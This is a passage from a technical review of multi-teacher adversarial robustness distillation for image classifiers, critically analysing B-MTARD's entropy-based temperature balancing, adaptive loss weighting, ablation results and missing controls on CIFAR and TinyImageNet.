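$$L_{\text{double}} = (1-\alpha)\, CE\big(f_C(x), f_S(x)\big) + \alpha\, CE\big(f_R(x'), f_S(x')\big) + \beta\, F_R(x')$$

Joint Distillation uses the same soft labels but replaces the last term with $\beta\,[(1-\alpha) F_C(x) + \alpha F_R(x')]$, so the student also learns from the clean teacher's features. The method learns a separate table of weights for each teacher.

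The first two terms train the student in the same way as MTARD's objective with fixed weights. α is 0.9, which leaves the clean teacher a tenth of the soft-label loss. In the limiting case above, the student's output would be 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.9 × 0.60 = 0.639, close to the robust teacher's 0.60. One would expect a small effect, and Takahashi and colleagues found one. With a Pre-Activation ResNet-18 student on CIFAR-10, the results were:

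| Method | Clean accuracy | AutoAttack accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| IBD, same training settings | 83.25% | 51.81% |
| IBD, its best training settings | 83.62% | 51.78% |
| Double Distillation | 84.08% | 51.69% |
| Joint Distillation | 84.02% | 51.89% |

Clean accuracy rose by 0.8 points over the baseline under the same settings, but by only 0.4 or 0.5 points over the better baseline. AutoAttack accuracy changed by no more than about 0.1 points, or ten test images. On CIFAR-100, Joint Distillation's clean accuracy was 1.2 points higher than IBD's, and its AutoAttack accuracy was 0.25 points lower. Training with two teachers took about one and a half times as long.

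Even this gain is hard to distinguish from the effect of changing the weight α. Takahashi and colleagues measure the trade-off by the harmonic mean of clean and robust accuracy, $2ab/(a+b)$, which penalises a low value of either more than the ordinary mean does. With robust accuracy measured by AutoAttack, Joint Distillation scores 64.16. IBD, which uses a single teacher, scores 63.96 at α = 0.9 and 64.19 at α = 0.85, where its clean accuracy is 83.65% and its AutoAttack accuracy is 52.07%. Lowering α slightly therefore did as well on this measure as adding a second teacher, although it didn't match Joint Distillation's clean accuracy.

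Larger students gained more. Takahashi and colleagues varied the student from 1 million to 21 million weights, with teachers of 46 million. The table gives each method's change relative to IBD, in percentage points:

| Student's weights | IBD: clean | IBD: AutoAttack | Double: clean | Double: AutoAttack | Joint: clean | Joint: AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 78.87% | 44.29% | −0.03 | +0.10 | +0.69 | −0.74 |
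| 5 million | 81.91% | 48.82% | +0.61 | −0.31 | +0.16 | −0.71 |
| 11 million | 83.62% | 51.78% | +0.46 | −0.09 | +0.40 | +0.11 |
| 21 million | 83.93% | 53.52% | +1.04 | −0.04 | +1.15 | −0.16 |

With 21 million weights, both methods gained about a point of clean accuracy and lost almost no robust accuracy. With 1 million, Joint Distillation traded one kind of accuracy for the other, and Double Distillation made no real difference. This fits the explanation of the conflict above, since a larger student can respond more precisely to each of two nearby images and so has less need to average its teachers' outputs. However, the gains don't rise steadily with size, and differences this small could vary from one training run to the next. The result is still awkward for distillation, which people usually use to get a small network.

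Takahashi and colleagues tried adding B-MTARD's balancing of weights and temperatures to Joint Distillation, but kept the fixed weights. The balancing pulled the student more strongly towards the clean teacher, which raised clean accuracy from 84.02% to 86.77% but lowered AutoAttack accuracy from 51.89% to 47.14%.

### Teachers that each resist a different attack

*Improving Adversarial Robustness Through Adaptive Learning-Driven Multi-Teacher Knowledge Distillation* (Ullah, Zaidi and Munir, 2025) proposes MTKD-AR, which uses four adversarially trained teachers and no clean one. One teacher was trained against FGSM, two against variants of FGSM, and one against PGD. The aim is to combine resistance to several attacks, whereas MTARD combines robustness with clean accuracy.

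The student sees only clean images. For each image, teacher $i$ gets a weight based on the cosine similarity between its logits $z_i$ and the student's logits $z_S$:

$$w_i = \frac{1 + \cos(z_S, z_i)}{\sum_j \big(1 + \cos(z_S, z_j)\big)}$$

Similarities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.8 and 0.5 give nearly equal weights of 0.27, 0.26, 0.26 and 0.21. The formula doesn't use the true label, so a teacher that makes the same mistake as the student gets more weight than one that predicts correctly. Ullah and colleagues nevertheless present the weights as a measure of how well each teacher predicts.

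On MNIST with a limit of 0.1, the student had 97.66% clean accuracy and 92.98% accuracy under PGD. Tsipras and colleagues got better results on both measures with plain adversarial training, though on a different network. The robustness figures are also doubtful. A student distilled from the PGD teacher alone scored 90.94% under PGD but 40.91% under FGSM, which is normally the weaker attack. Ullah and colleagues describe testing how attacks transfer to a clone of the attacked network, so they may not have computed every attack against the student itself. They also didn't use AutoAttack, which is especially important here because the student never trained on attacked images.

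*MMT-ARD* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2025) also pairs a clean and a robust teacher, but for vision-language models, which match images with text. The clean teacher is the original CLIP, a widely used model of this type, and the robust teacher is an adversarially fine-tuned CLIP. For each image, the robust teacher gets more weight the more confident it is relative to the clean teacher. For a ViT-B-32 student on ImageNet at a perturbation limit of 1/255, clean accuracy rose from 61.84% to 63.48% and accuracy under PGD from 49.00% to 49.34%. Li and colleagues claim a robust gain of 4.32 points, but that assumes a baseline of 45.02% rather than the 49.00% in their own table. At 4/255, the student's robust accuracy was 0.8 points below the baseline's.

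## Balancing the teachers' temperatures

MTARD's clean teacher is far more confident than its robust one, so it influences the student more. B-MTARD, its 2023 successor by Zhao and colleagues, tries to even this out with Entropy-Based Balance, which changes each teacher's temperature during training. Each teacher has a single temperature for all images, and the student's temperature stays at 1. B-MTARD also uses a separate rule to adjust the weights of the two losses.

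### Knowledge scale

Zhao and colleagues measure how much a teacher has to pass on by how far its output is from that of an untrained network. They assume that an untrained network gives each of the $C$ classes a probability of $1/C$. The KL divergence of the teacher's distribution $P$ from this uniform distribution $U$ is then

$$KL(P\,\|\,U) = \sum_i p_i \log\frac{p_i}{1/C} = \sum_i p_i \log p_i + \log C = \log C - H(P).$$

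This quantity, the knowledge scale, is zero for a teacher that gives every class equal probability and $\log C$ for one that puts all its probability on a single class. For the toy teacher with logits (4, 1, 0), raising the temperature from 1 to 2 lowers the knowledge scale from 0.824 to 0.347.

The knowledge scale is also the distillation loss of an untrained student, whose predictions are uniform. A teacher with a larger knowledge scale therefore starts with a larger loss and would plausibly dominate early training. Later, the losses depend on what the student has learned from each teacher.

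The paper's definition puts the untrained network first and the teacher second, but its proof expands the divergence in the order shown above. Only the proof's order gives $\log C - H(P)$. The reverse divergence has no upper limit, because it grows without bound as the teacher's probability for any class approaches zero. The MTARD paper also prints the arguments of its training loss in reverse, so the mismatch is probably a habit of notation. It doesn't affect the method, which uses the entropies directly.

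### The update rule

Raising the temperature always raises the entropy, unless all the logits are equal. The derivative is

$$\frac{dH}{dT} = \frac{\mathrm{Var}_P(z)}{T^3},$$

where $\mathrm{Var}_P(z)$ is the variance of the logits when each class counts in proportion to its probability. A variance can't be negative. For the logits (4, 1, 0), the derivative is 0.65 at temperature 1 and 0.28 at temperature 2.

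To bring two entropies together, it is therefore enough to know which is lower. Let $H_C$ be the clean teacher's entropy on the original images and $H_R$ the robust teacher's entropy on the attacked ones. The temperatures change by

$$T_C \leftarrow T_C + 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}(H_R - H_C), \qquad T_R \leftarrow T_R - 0.001\,\mathrm{sign}(H_R - H_C),$$

and both must stay between 1 and 10. The step has the same size whether the entropies are close or far apart. Suppose every batch looks like a single image of a cat:

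1. The clean teacher's logits for the original image are (4, 1, 0), with an entropy of 0.274. The robust teacher's probabilities for the attacked image are (0.60, 0.30, 0.10), with an entropy of 0.898.
2. The clean teacher has the lower entropy, so its temperature rises to 1.001 and its entropy to 0.275. The rule would lower the robust teacher's temperature to 0.999, but the lower bound keeps it at 1.
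3. After 1,000 updates, the clean teacher's temperature is 2 and its entropy 0.752, still the lower of the two.
4. After about 1,730 updates, the entropies meet at a temperature of 2.73. The clean teacher's soft label is now (0.64, 0.21, 0.15) instead of (0.94, 0.05, 0.02). From here on, the temperatures move up and down in small steps.

Softening the clean teacher brings the two targets closer together. If the student has to give the same output for both images and the two losses are weighted equally, its lowest possible loss falls from 0.086 to 0.006.

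### Why the student's temperature stays at 1

Ordinary distillation divides the teacher's and student's logits by the same temperature. If the teacher's logits are (4, 1, 0), a student that matches it at temperature 2 also has logits of (4, 1, 0), up to an added constant. B-MTARD applies the temperature only to the teacher, so the student has to produce the softened probabilities at temperature 1, which requires logits of (2, 0.5, 0).

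The balancing depends on this difference. In the earlier two-class example, the student's logit gap had to change by 4.2 between the original and the attacked image. With the clean teacher at temperature 2 and the student at 1, the required change falls to 1.9. If the student had also used temperature 2 on the original images, the required change would have stayed at 4.2.

The drawback of softening the clean teacher is that the student becomes less confident, because it learns from the kind of targets a less confident teacher would produce. But the student trains and runs at the same temperature, so it avoids the inflated logits of defensive distillation.

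Some evidence from ordinary distillation supports the choice. According to *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* (2026), Zheng and Yang found in 2024 that students generalised better when a temperature was applied only to the teacher.

### Which teacher changes

Zhao and colleagues report both teachers' knowledge scales on CIFAR-10 before and after balancing. Subtracting each value from log 10, or 2.3026, gives the entropies:

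| Teacher | Knowledge scale before | Knowledge scale after | Entropy before | Entropy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.2518 | 1.2480 | 0.0508 | 1.0546 |
| Robust | 1.3379 | 1.3249 | 0.9647 | 0.9777 |

The gap between the teachers' knowledge scales shrinks from 0.914 to 0.077 because the clean teacher's scale falls 77 times as far as the robust teacher's. The clean teacher ends up slightly less confident than the robust one.

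This pattern arises because both temperatures start at 1, the lowest value allowed, and the robust teacher starts with the higher entropy. The rule would sharpen the robust teacher's predictions by lowering its temperature, but the temperature can't go below 1. Only the clean teacher's temperature can change until the two entropies are equal. Although the equations treat the teachers alike, in practice the method mostly softens the clean teacher's predictions. This is an inference from the rule and the average knowledge scales, which agree closely.

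A rough estimate of this softening assumes that the clean teacher gives one class the same high probability on every image and splits the rest equally among the other nine. An entropy of 0.0508 then corresponds to a probability of 99.4% for the favoured class. Raising the entropy to 1.0546 takes a temperature of about 2.15, which lowers that probability to 76.7%. A real teacher's confidence varies from image to image, so the actual temperature could be quite different.

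The adjustment probably takes up only a small part of training. With batches of 128 images, a common size, one pass through CIFAR-10 has 391 updates. A temperature can then reach 2.15 in three passes and even the upper bound of 10 in 23, while runs in this field often last 200 or 300 passes. After that, the rule changes the temperatures only if the teachers' entropies drift. The clean teacher gets the same images in every pass, apart from any random augmentation. The robust teacher's inputs change as the attacks on the student change, but its knowledge scale hardly moved.

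### The starting temperature

The two temperatures move by equal and opposite steps, so their sum stays constant unless one of them reaches a bound. Many pairs of temperatures give equal entropies, and the pair that training reaches therefore depends largely on the starting temperatures.

These pairs can be very different, as the simplified teacher shows. If the robust teacher also gives one class the highest probability and splits the rest equally among the other nine, its entropy of 0.9647 corresponds to a probability of 79% for the top class. If both temperatures start at 1, they settle at about 2.1 for the clean teacher and 1 for the robust one, and both teachers give the top class 79%. If both start at 5, they settle at about 6.7 and 3.3. The entropies are again equal, but both teachers give the top class only 25% and each other class more than 8%.

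Zhao and colleagues tested the starting temperature on CIFAR-10:

| Starting temperature | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88.20% | 51.68% |
| 5 | 89.27% | 47.89% |

Starting at the higher temperature raised clean accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered accuracy under attack by 3.8 points, so the average of the two fell from 69.9% to 68.6%. A starting temperature of 1 is therefore reasonable if both accuracies count equally. But balancing the teachers' entropies doesn't determine the balance between clean and robust accuracy, because the starting temperature also moves the student along the trade-off, much as the coefficient in TRADES does.

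It is less clear why the higher starting temperature favours clean accuracy in particular. It softens the robust teacher's labels as well as the clean teacher's, which gives the student weaker guidance on attacked images. The loss weights also adapt during training and may respond to the softer labels, so the test doesn't isolate the effect of temperature.

### Whether entropy measures knowledge

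Entropy does not depend on which class is correct, so a teacher that is always certain and always wrong would have the highest possible knowledge scale. For a picture of a cat, the soft labels (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) and (0.30, 0.60, 0.10) have the same entropy and therefore the same knowledge scale, even though the second gives dog the highest probability.

Matching entropies can remove a useful difference in confidence between the teachers. In the earlier case where the robust teacher wrongly gave (0.30, 0.70), an equal mix with the clean teacher's (0.99, 0.01) still favoured the correct class because the clean teacher was more confident. If the clean teacher's entropy has to match the robust teacher's, its label becomes (0.70, 0.30), and the average is (0.50, 0.50), which favours neither class. B-MTARD has one temperature per teacher and can't match the entropies image by image, so real labels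 will rarely cancel exactly.

Such errors may be uncommon in practice. Lee and Chung sorted adversarial images crafted against the student by the entropy of the robust teacher's output. Even among the 20% with the highest entropy, the teachers were right more than 94% of the time. So a robust teacher that is uncertain is usually still correct, and a measure that ignores correctness does less harm when both teachers are mostly correct.

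Entropy also doesn't measure how a teacher ranks the wrong classes. *A Survey on Recent Teacher-student Learning Studies* (2023) divides what distillation provides into guidance towards the correct class, smoothing that restrains the student's confidence, and information about differences among the wrong classes. The soft labels (0.64, 0.18, 0.18) and (0.60, 0.30, 0.10) have nearly the same entropy, but the first gives no information about differences among the wrong classes because it assigns them equal probability.

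Raising the temperature first makes this information clearer and then obscures it. For the logits (4, 1, 0), the difference between the probabilities for dog and car is 0.03 at temperature 1, peaks at 0.07 near temperature 2.4, and returns to 0.03 at temperature 10, while the entropy keeps rising. *Exploring Dark Knowledge under Various Teacher Capacities and Addressing Capacity Mismatch* (2024) therefore chooses a temperature for each image that makes the probabilities of the wrong classes as distinct as possible. This criterion gives no reason to stop adjusting the temperatures where the two teachers' entropies are equal, as B-MTARD does.

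Experiments outside adversarial training suggest that this information matters more than the level of confidence. *ADS-C* (2026), a paper on copying a classifier from its outputs, compared students of teachers with different fixed temperatures. A temperature of 4 improved the student by 4.7 points on CIFAR-100 and by 1.6 points on TinyImageNet. On CIFAR-10, a temperature of 10 gave the teacher the same median confidence as the CIFAR-100 teacher had at temperature 4 (0.42), but made the student 5.2 points worse. The paper's explanation is that a CIFAR-10 teacher's outputs contain much less information about the wrong classes.

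Adjusting the temperature also can't make two teachers interchangeable. *When Less Data Favors Smaller Teachers* (2026) reports results for students trained on a random 10% of the images, with teacher temperatures from 1 to 32. At its best temperature, the widest teacher produced a student with 47.29% accuracy, while a much narrower one produced a student with 63.69%. Temperature doesn't change the order in which a teacher ranks the classes, so it can't remove every difference between two teachers.

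### Whether the entropies should be equal

An attacked image is often harder to classify than the original, so a well-calibrated teacher should be less confident in its prediction. Some of the difference in confidence between the teachers that B-MTARD removes may therefore be worth keeping.

An alternative is to choose the temperature at which a teacher's confidence matches its accuracy. In the rough calculation above, the clean teacher gives its top class a probability of 99.4% before balancing and 76.7% afterwards. Its test accuracy is 93.18%, so by this standard it is overconfident before balancing and underconfident afterwards. The comparison is loose because the student learns from soft labels on the training images, where a network is usually more accurate. *SGD-Based Knowledge Distillation with Bayesian Teachers* offers some indirect support for this approach. Temperature mattered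 less for students of Bayesian teachers, which account for uncertainty in their weights, than for students of ordinary ones. That would make sense if temperature partly corrects overconfidence.

A single temperature per teacher also treats easy and difficult images alike, although the link Lee and Chung found between a teacher's entropy and its student's robustness concerned only images the student could not learn. Later methods vary the temperature, but in opposite directions. *Temperature-Adaptive Transformed Teacher Matching* (2026) learns a temperature for each image in ordinary distillation and ends up with softer labels for difficult images. *Improving Adversarial Robust Fairness via Anti-Bias Soft Label Distillation* (2023) sets the temperature by class to make a robust student's error rates more equal, and its analysis favours sharper labels for hard classes and softer ones for easy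 classes. The right temperature evidently depends on the goal, and equal entropy is a convenient rule that has not been proven to give the best student.

### Two missing controls

Since the method mostly softens the clean teacher, the obvious control is a clean teacher with a higher, fixed temperature, with the robust teacher's temperature kept at 1. The B-MTARD paper doesn't include this control. Its starting-temperature test isn't a substitute, because it raises both temperatures and then lets them change. If a fixed temperature of 2 or 3 produced an equally good student, the benefit would come from softer labels, and the entropy rule would only be a way to find the temperature. The rule could still save some tuning, especially on a new dataset or with a new pair of teachers, but the user would have to choose a starting temperature.

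The paper also lacks a control with label smoothing, which mixes the true label with a uniform distribution over the classes. If the uniform distribution has weight $s$ and there are $C$ classes, the correct class gets $1 - s + s/C$ and every other class gets $s/C$. With ten classes and $s = 0.26$, the correct class gets 76.6% and each of the others 2.6%. Label smoothing can therefore produce, without a teacher, almost exactly the label that the simplified clean teacher gives after balancing.

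A real clean teacher gives different wrong classes different probabilities, and any advantage it has over label smoothing on correctly classified images must come from those differences. The *ADS-C* results suggest that the differences help little on CIFAR-10 and more on CIFAR-100. A fair test would therefore cover both datasets and keep the robust teacher and the attacked images the same. For the original images, it would train one student on smoothed true labels, one with a clean teacher at a fixed temperature, and one with Entropy-Based Balance.

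## Balancing the loss weights

MTARD updates the weights of its two losses after every batch with a rule called Adaptive Normalization Loss. B-MTARD uses the same rule under the name Normalization Loss Balance. The rule gives more weight to the teacher from which the student has learned less so far.

### What MTARD took from GradNorm

The rule comes from multi-task learning, in which one network learns several tasks at once, such as estimating the depth of every pixel in a photograph and naming the object it belongs to. The training loss is a weighted sum of the task losses, and a task with large gradients can crowd out the others. Chen, Badrinarayanan and colleagues (2017), in *GradNorm*, proposed adjusting the weights during training so that all tasks progress at similar rates. They measure progress by the relative loss,

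$$\tilde L_i(t) = \frac{L_i(t)}{L_i(0)},$$

where $L_i(0)$ is the loss of task $i$ at the start and $L_i(t)$ its loss at step $t$. A relative loss of 0.2 means that a fifth of the original loss remains.

GradNorm also measures $G_i$, the size of the gradient of each weighted loss, usually in the last layer that the tasks share. It moves the weights towards values that satisfy

$$G_i = \bar G \left(\frac{\tilde L_i}{\text{mean of all } \tilde L}\right)^{\alpha},$$

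where $\bar G$ is the average gradient size. A task that has fallen behind gets a larger gradient, and the exponent α sets how much larger.

Zhao and colleagues kept the relative loss and the exponent, which they call β, but dropped the gradients. Their weights depend only on the relative losses. At an exponent of 1, the two methods aim for

$$\text{GradNorm: } w_i \propto \frac{\tilde L_i}{g_i} \qquad\qquad \text{MTARD: } w_i \propto \tilde L_i,$$

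where $g_i$ is the size of the gradient before weighting. They agree only if the unweighted gradients are equally large. Suppose the relative losses are 0.2 on clean images and 0.5 on attacked ones. With equal gradients, both methods give the adversarial loss a weight of 0.714. If the clean gradient is three times as large, GradNorm raises that weight to 0.88, while MTARD leaves it at 0.714. The clean loss then still has the larger influence on the student, although it is the one that is ahead.

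The survey *Multi-Task Learning with Deep Neural Networks* (2020) covers a similar shortcut, Loss-Balanced Task Weighting, which also sets weights from the ratio of current to initial loss. Another survey, *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* (2020), warns that a method based only on how fast losses change needs the losses to start at similar sizes, or one task can still overwhelm the others. B-MTARD's temperature balancing partly meets this condition, because teachers with equal entropies give an untrained student equal losses.

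Setting the loss weights without measuring gradients saves little time. In one GradNorm experiment, measuring them in a single layer added about 5% to training time, and the attack already takes up most of the time in adversarial training.

### One update

Let $w_{adv}$ be the weight of the adversarial loss. The clean loss gets the rest, $1 - w_{adv}$. The rule first computes a target weight and then moves the current weight a small part of the way towards it:

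$$r_{adv} = \frac{\tilde L_{adv}^{\,\beta}}{\tilde L_{nat}^{\,\beta} + \tilde L_{adv}^{\,\beta}}, \qquad w_{adv} \leftarrow 0.025\, r_{adv} + 0.975\, w_{adv}.$$

With β = 1, the setting in both papers, an update runs as follows:

1. On the very first batch, the program records the initial losses, say 2.25 for clean images and 1.34 for attacked ones. These are close to the two teachers' knowledge scales before balancing, as one would expect for an untrained student.
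2. Later in training, the losses are 0.45 and 0.67. The relative losses are 0.45/2.25 = 0.20 and 0.67/1.34 = 0.50.
3. The target weight for the adversarial loss is 0.50/(0.20 + 0.50) = 0.714.
4. If the current weight is 0.500, the new one is 0.025 × 0.714 + 0.975 × 0.500, or about 0.505.
5. The student takes one training step with weights of 0.505 and 0.495.

If the relative losses stayed the same, the weight would move half of the way to its target in 27 batches and 90% of the way in 91, less than a quarter of a pass through CIFAR-10. The rate of 0.025 therefore smooths out differences between batches, and the delay it adds is short compared with a run of 300 passes.

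Zhao and colleagues say the goal is to make the two relative losses equal, but the rule can usually only narrow the gap between them. Once the weights reach their targets, their ratio at β = 1 equals the ratio of the relative losses. Weights of 0.714 and 0.286 therefore require one relative loss to be 2.5 times the other. If the relative losses became equal, the weights would return to one half each, and the gap would reopen unless equal weights happened to produce equal progress. A larger β leaves a smaller gap. At β = 4, the same weights require a ratio of only 1.26 between the relative losses.

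### How much each component adds

The B-MTARD paper tests both components on CIFAR-10 with a ResNet-18 student. The metric is weighted robust accuracy, here the plain average of clean and robust accuracy. The control uses both teachers with fixed weights of 0.5 and no temperature balancing.

Zhao and colleagues give the scores of MTARD and B-MTARD and the gains from adaptive weights. Subtracting the gains from the scores gives the first and third columns below:

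| Attack | Fixed equal weights | Adaptive weights (MTARD) | Temperature balancing, fixed equal weights | Both (B-MTARD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps of 2/255 | 68.18% | 69.05% | 69.61% | 69.94% |
| PGD, 20 steps of 0.003 | 69.92% | 70.48% | 71.07% | 71.30% |
| Carlini-Wagner attack, 30 steps | 67.37% | 67.97% | 68.89% | 69.04% |

Under the PGD attack in the top row, adaptive weights add 0.87 points without temperature balancing and 0.33 with it. Temperature balancing adds 0.89 points on top of adaptive weights. Its gain without them is 69.61 − 68.18, or about 1.43 points. So temperature balancing does more in either order, and the same holds for the other two attacks. (For the Carlini-Wagner attack, the paper's text puts the gain from adding temperature balancing to MTARD at 0.94 points, but its own results differ by 1.07.)

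The components' gains overlap under the first attack, where their separate gains sum to 2.30 points but combining them adds only 1.76. A plausible reason is that softening the clean teacher already reduces its influence on the student, which leaves less for the loss weights to correct.

Adding temperature balancing to MTARD raised clean accuracy from 87.36% to 88.20% and AutoAttack accuracy from 46.18% to 47.44%. For adaptive weights, the paper gives only the gains in the average, so one accuracy may have fallen while the other rose by more.

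Zhao and colleagues report no repeated runs or error bars. A gain of 0.33 points in the average is 66 more correct answers out of 20,000, counting each of the 10,000 test images once clean and once attacked. For each run, they report the checkpoint with the highest weighted robust accuracy, which can favour a run that fluctuates more. The gain of 1.43 points is more likely than the gain of 0.33 to appear again in a repeated run.

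The papers also plot the training losses. With adaptive weights, the relative losses lie closer together, so the rule works as Zhao and colleagues intended. The total loss also oscillates less, but this is less informative because the total depends on the weights as well as the student. For example, a student with losses of 0.45 and 0.67 has a total loss of 0.56 with equal weights and 0.61 with weights of 0.286 and 0.714.

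### The exponent

A larger β makes the target weights more extreme. For relative losses of 0.20 and 0.50, the target adversarial weight is 0.61 at β = 0.5, 0.71 at β = 1, 0.98 at β = 4 and more than 0.999 at β = 10. Zhao and colleagues tried all four values with temperature balancing switched on:

| β | Clean accuracy | PGD accuracy (steps of 2/255) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 88.51% | 50.24% | 69.38% |
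| 1 | 88.20% | 51.68% | 69.94% |
| 4 | 89.10% | 50.01% | 69.56% |
| 10 | 88.63% | 49.09% | 68.86% |

They chose β = 1, which has the best average under all three attacks. It also has the lowest clean accuracy of the four, so a user who cares more about clean images might prefer β = 4.

The ablation adds a fifth value, β = 0, where both targets are always one half. This is the student with temperature balancing and fixed equal weights. Its average of 69.61% is higher than those for β = 0.5, 4 and 10. Only one of the four adaptive settings beat fixed equal weights, by 0.33 points.

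The average also follows an odd pattern as β increases from 0, falling at 0.5, rising at 1, and falling again at 4 and 10. If adaptive weighting helped, we would expect a mild version of it to help a little. Differences between training runs are a simpler explanation than a real peak at β = 1, but without repeated runs we can't rule out either.

### Why equal progress should be the best compromise

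Neither paper proves that equal relative progress gives the best student. Some algebra shows what the rule actually prefers. If the weights have reached their targets at β = 1, the student's update follows, up to a positive factor,

$$\frac{L_{nat}}{L_{nat}(0)}\nabla L_{nat} + \frac{L_{adv}}{L_{adv}(0)}\nabla L_{adv} = \nabla\left[\frac{L_{nat}^2}{2L_{nat}(0)} + \frac{L_{adv}^2}{2L_{adv}(0)}\right],$$

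treating the attacked images and the teachers' labels as fixed. The adaptive rule thus behaves like a loss that never changes its form, the sum of the squared losses, each divided by its initial value. Squaring makes a large remaining loss count for more than a small one. That is a reasonable preference, but it is a choice, like the choice of a fixed weight.

Other balancing methods described in *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* include uncertainty weighting, which gives less weight to tasks with noisy labels, and Dynamic Task Prioritization, which gives more weight to difficult tasks. Dynamic Task Prioritization can measure difficulty by accuracy $\kappa$, with a weight of $-(1-\kappa)^\gamma \log \kappa$. For a student with 88% clean and 52% robust accuracy, the adversarial loss would then get about 95% of the weight at γ = 1. The survey suggests that the right strategy may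 have to be decided case by case.

The rule also can't be adjusted to the user's priorities, so someone who needs robustness above all gets the same weights as someone whose images are mostly clean. Chen and colleagues designed GradNorm for tasks that can benefit from sharing features, whereas the two teachers here provide partly incompatible target outputs.

Relative loss is an imperfect measure of progress because a student can have a high loss without making mistakes. For example, if the softened label for a picture of a cat is (0.64, 0.21, 0.15), a student that outputs (0.94, 0.05, 0.02) has a loss of 0.40 even though it classifies the picture correctly. The rule would count this excess confidence as a sign that the student still has more to learn from the clean teacher.

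### A yardstick from a single batch

Every relative loss depends on $L(0)$, which the program records once, from one batch of 128 images and a randomly initialised student. *Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* calls such ratios noisy and dependent on initialization. At β = 1, an initial clean loss measured 10% too high would raise the target weight in the worked example only from 0.714 to 0.733, but the error would last for the whole run.

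The changing temperatures cause a larger error, because the program records the initial losses before B-MTARD softens the clean teacher. On CIFAR-10, the softening lowers an untrained student's clean loss from about 2.25 to 1.25 and leaves its adversarial loss near 1.3, but the rule still divides the clean loss by 2.25.

Suppose a student has a fifth of each loss left to learn, measured against the current labels. Its clean loss is then about 0.25 and its adversarial loss about 0.26. The rule divides these by the initial losses, which were measured against the original labels, and gets relative losses of 0.11 and 0.20. The adversarial loss therefore gets a target weight of 0.64. B-MTARD weights the robust teacher more heavily even though the student has made equal progress on both losses. MTARD doesn't have this problem, because its teachers' temperatures stay fixed.

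The bias toward the robust teacher may do no harm, and a weight above one half on that teacher might even explain the gain of 0.33 points. The bias should grow with β, since a larger exponent magnifies the same error. But the student trained at β = 10 had higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than the one trained at β = 1, the opposite of what extra weight on the robust teacher would normally do. Either another effect outweighs that of the outdated reference, or the runs vary too much to show it.

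Chen and colleagues suggest replacing an unreliable initial loss with its theoretical value, which is $\log C$ for cross-entropy with $C$ classes. The equivalent for distillation is the teacher's knowledge scale. B-MTARD could use it as a better reference than the initial loss and update it whenever the temperatures change. Neither paper tries this, although it would add almost no computation because B-MTARD already computes the required entropies for every batch.

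Some losses also stop falling for reasons that more weight can't fix. Chen and colleagues found that a network trained on photographs of faces got stuck always predicting the most common answer on two tasks, recognising glasses and head pose. GradNorm tends to keep raising the weights of such tasks. A small student may have the same problem with attacked images, since Lee and Chung found that ResNet-18 failed to learn a tenth of the CIFAR-10 training images robustly. If the adversarial loss levels off while the clean loss keeps falling, MTARD's rule moves weight to the adversarial loss even if the student can't reduce it further.

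### The comparison with fixed weights

Zhao and colleagues present MTARD's lack of deliberate loss-weight tuning as an advantage. The only fixed weights they test are 0.5 for each loss. If an adaptive weight stays near 0.6 for most of training, for example, the gain could come from 0.6 being a better weight than 0.5 rather than from changing the weight during the run.

Training settles where the two weighted gradients cancel, so a run that uses the adaptive rule's final weights from the start has the same stationary points as the adaptive run, if the labels are the same. The adaptive rule may still produce a different student, because a neural network has many stationary points and the early weights influence which one it reaches. That effect would depend on the path of training and needs a separate test.

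Chen and colleagues ran such a test for GradNorm. They averaged each task's weight over a run, then trained a new network with those averages held fixed. With their larger network, the fixed weights did slightly better than GradNorm on two of three tasks on both versions of an indoor-scene dataset. With a smaller network, GradNorm did better on all three. So GradNorm's benefit came partly from finding good weights and partly, in some networks, from changing them during training. They also trained 100 networks with random fixed weights, and none matched GradNorm, although they compared the networks after only 15,000 of the usual 80,000 training steps.

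*Multi-Task Learning for Dense Prediction Tasks* reached a less favourable result. The table gives the average change in performance relative to a separate network for each task:

| Weights | Two tasks (NYUD-v2) | Five tasks (PASCAL) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed, equal | +0.41% | −3.99% |
| Fixed, best from a search | +0.41% | −2.86% |
| GradNorm | +1.45% | −3.97% |
| Dynamic Weight Averaging | −0.28% | −2.94% |
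| Uncertainty weighting | −0.23% | −4.60% |

GradNorm did best on two tasks but no better than equal weights on five. Dynamic Weight Averaging is closest to MTARD's rule because it also uses only the losses, taking the ratio between their values at the last two steps. It did worse than the best fixed weights on both datasets. None of these tasks involves attacks or teachers, so the results are only a reason for caution about adaptive weighting.

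Adaptive weighting is most useful with many tasks, when there are too many possible combinations of weights to search. With two teachers there is only one weight to choose. Nine runs, with the adversarial weight fixed at values from 0.1 to 0.9 in steps of 0.1, would trace the combinations of clean and robust accuracy that fixed weights can reach. If the adaptive student had higher robust accuracy than a fixed-weight student with the same clean accuracy, adapting the weights would have improved the trade-off. If it fell on the same curve, the adaptive rule would only have selected a trade-off that a fixed weight could also reach. Every run would have to set the temperatures by the same procedure, so that softer labels couldn't explain the difference. The B-MTARD paper already reports seven different runs to choose β and the starting temperature, so nine more would be a modest addition.

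## Whether two teachers improve the trade-off or shift it

A student with higher clean accuracy and lower robust accuracy than another model may only be at a different point on the same trade-off. To improve the trade-off, a student must be no worse on either accuracy and better on at least one. On CIFAR-10, B-MTARD's ResNet-18 meets this test against plain adversarial training but not against RSLAD, which uses only the robust teacher.

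A student that fails this strict test can still be useful if no earlier method achieved the same combination of clean and robust accuracy. It therefore also matters whether a simpler method could achieve the same accuracies.

### The experiments

Zhao and colleagues tested B-MTARD on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet. They trained a MobileNet-V2 on each dataset, as well as a ResNet-18 on the two CIFAR datasets and the closely related PreActResNet-18 on TinyImageNet. The CIFAR teachers are the same as MTARD's, and the robust ones have AutoAttack accuracies of 53.08% on CIFAR-10 and 30.03% on CIFAR-100. Both TinyImageNet teachers are PreActResNet-34s. The clean one has 66.05% clean accuracy, and the robust one has 52.76% clean accuracy and 18.92% AutoAttack accuracy.

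ARD and RSLAD learn from the same robust teachers as MTARD on the CIFAR datasets, which makes the comparison fairer than most between papers. Every attack has a perturbation limit of 8/255.

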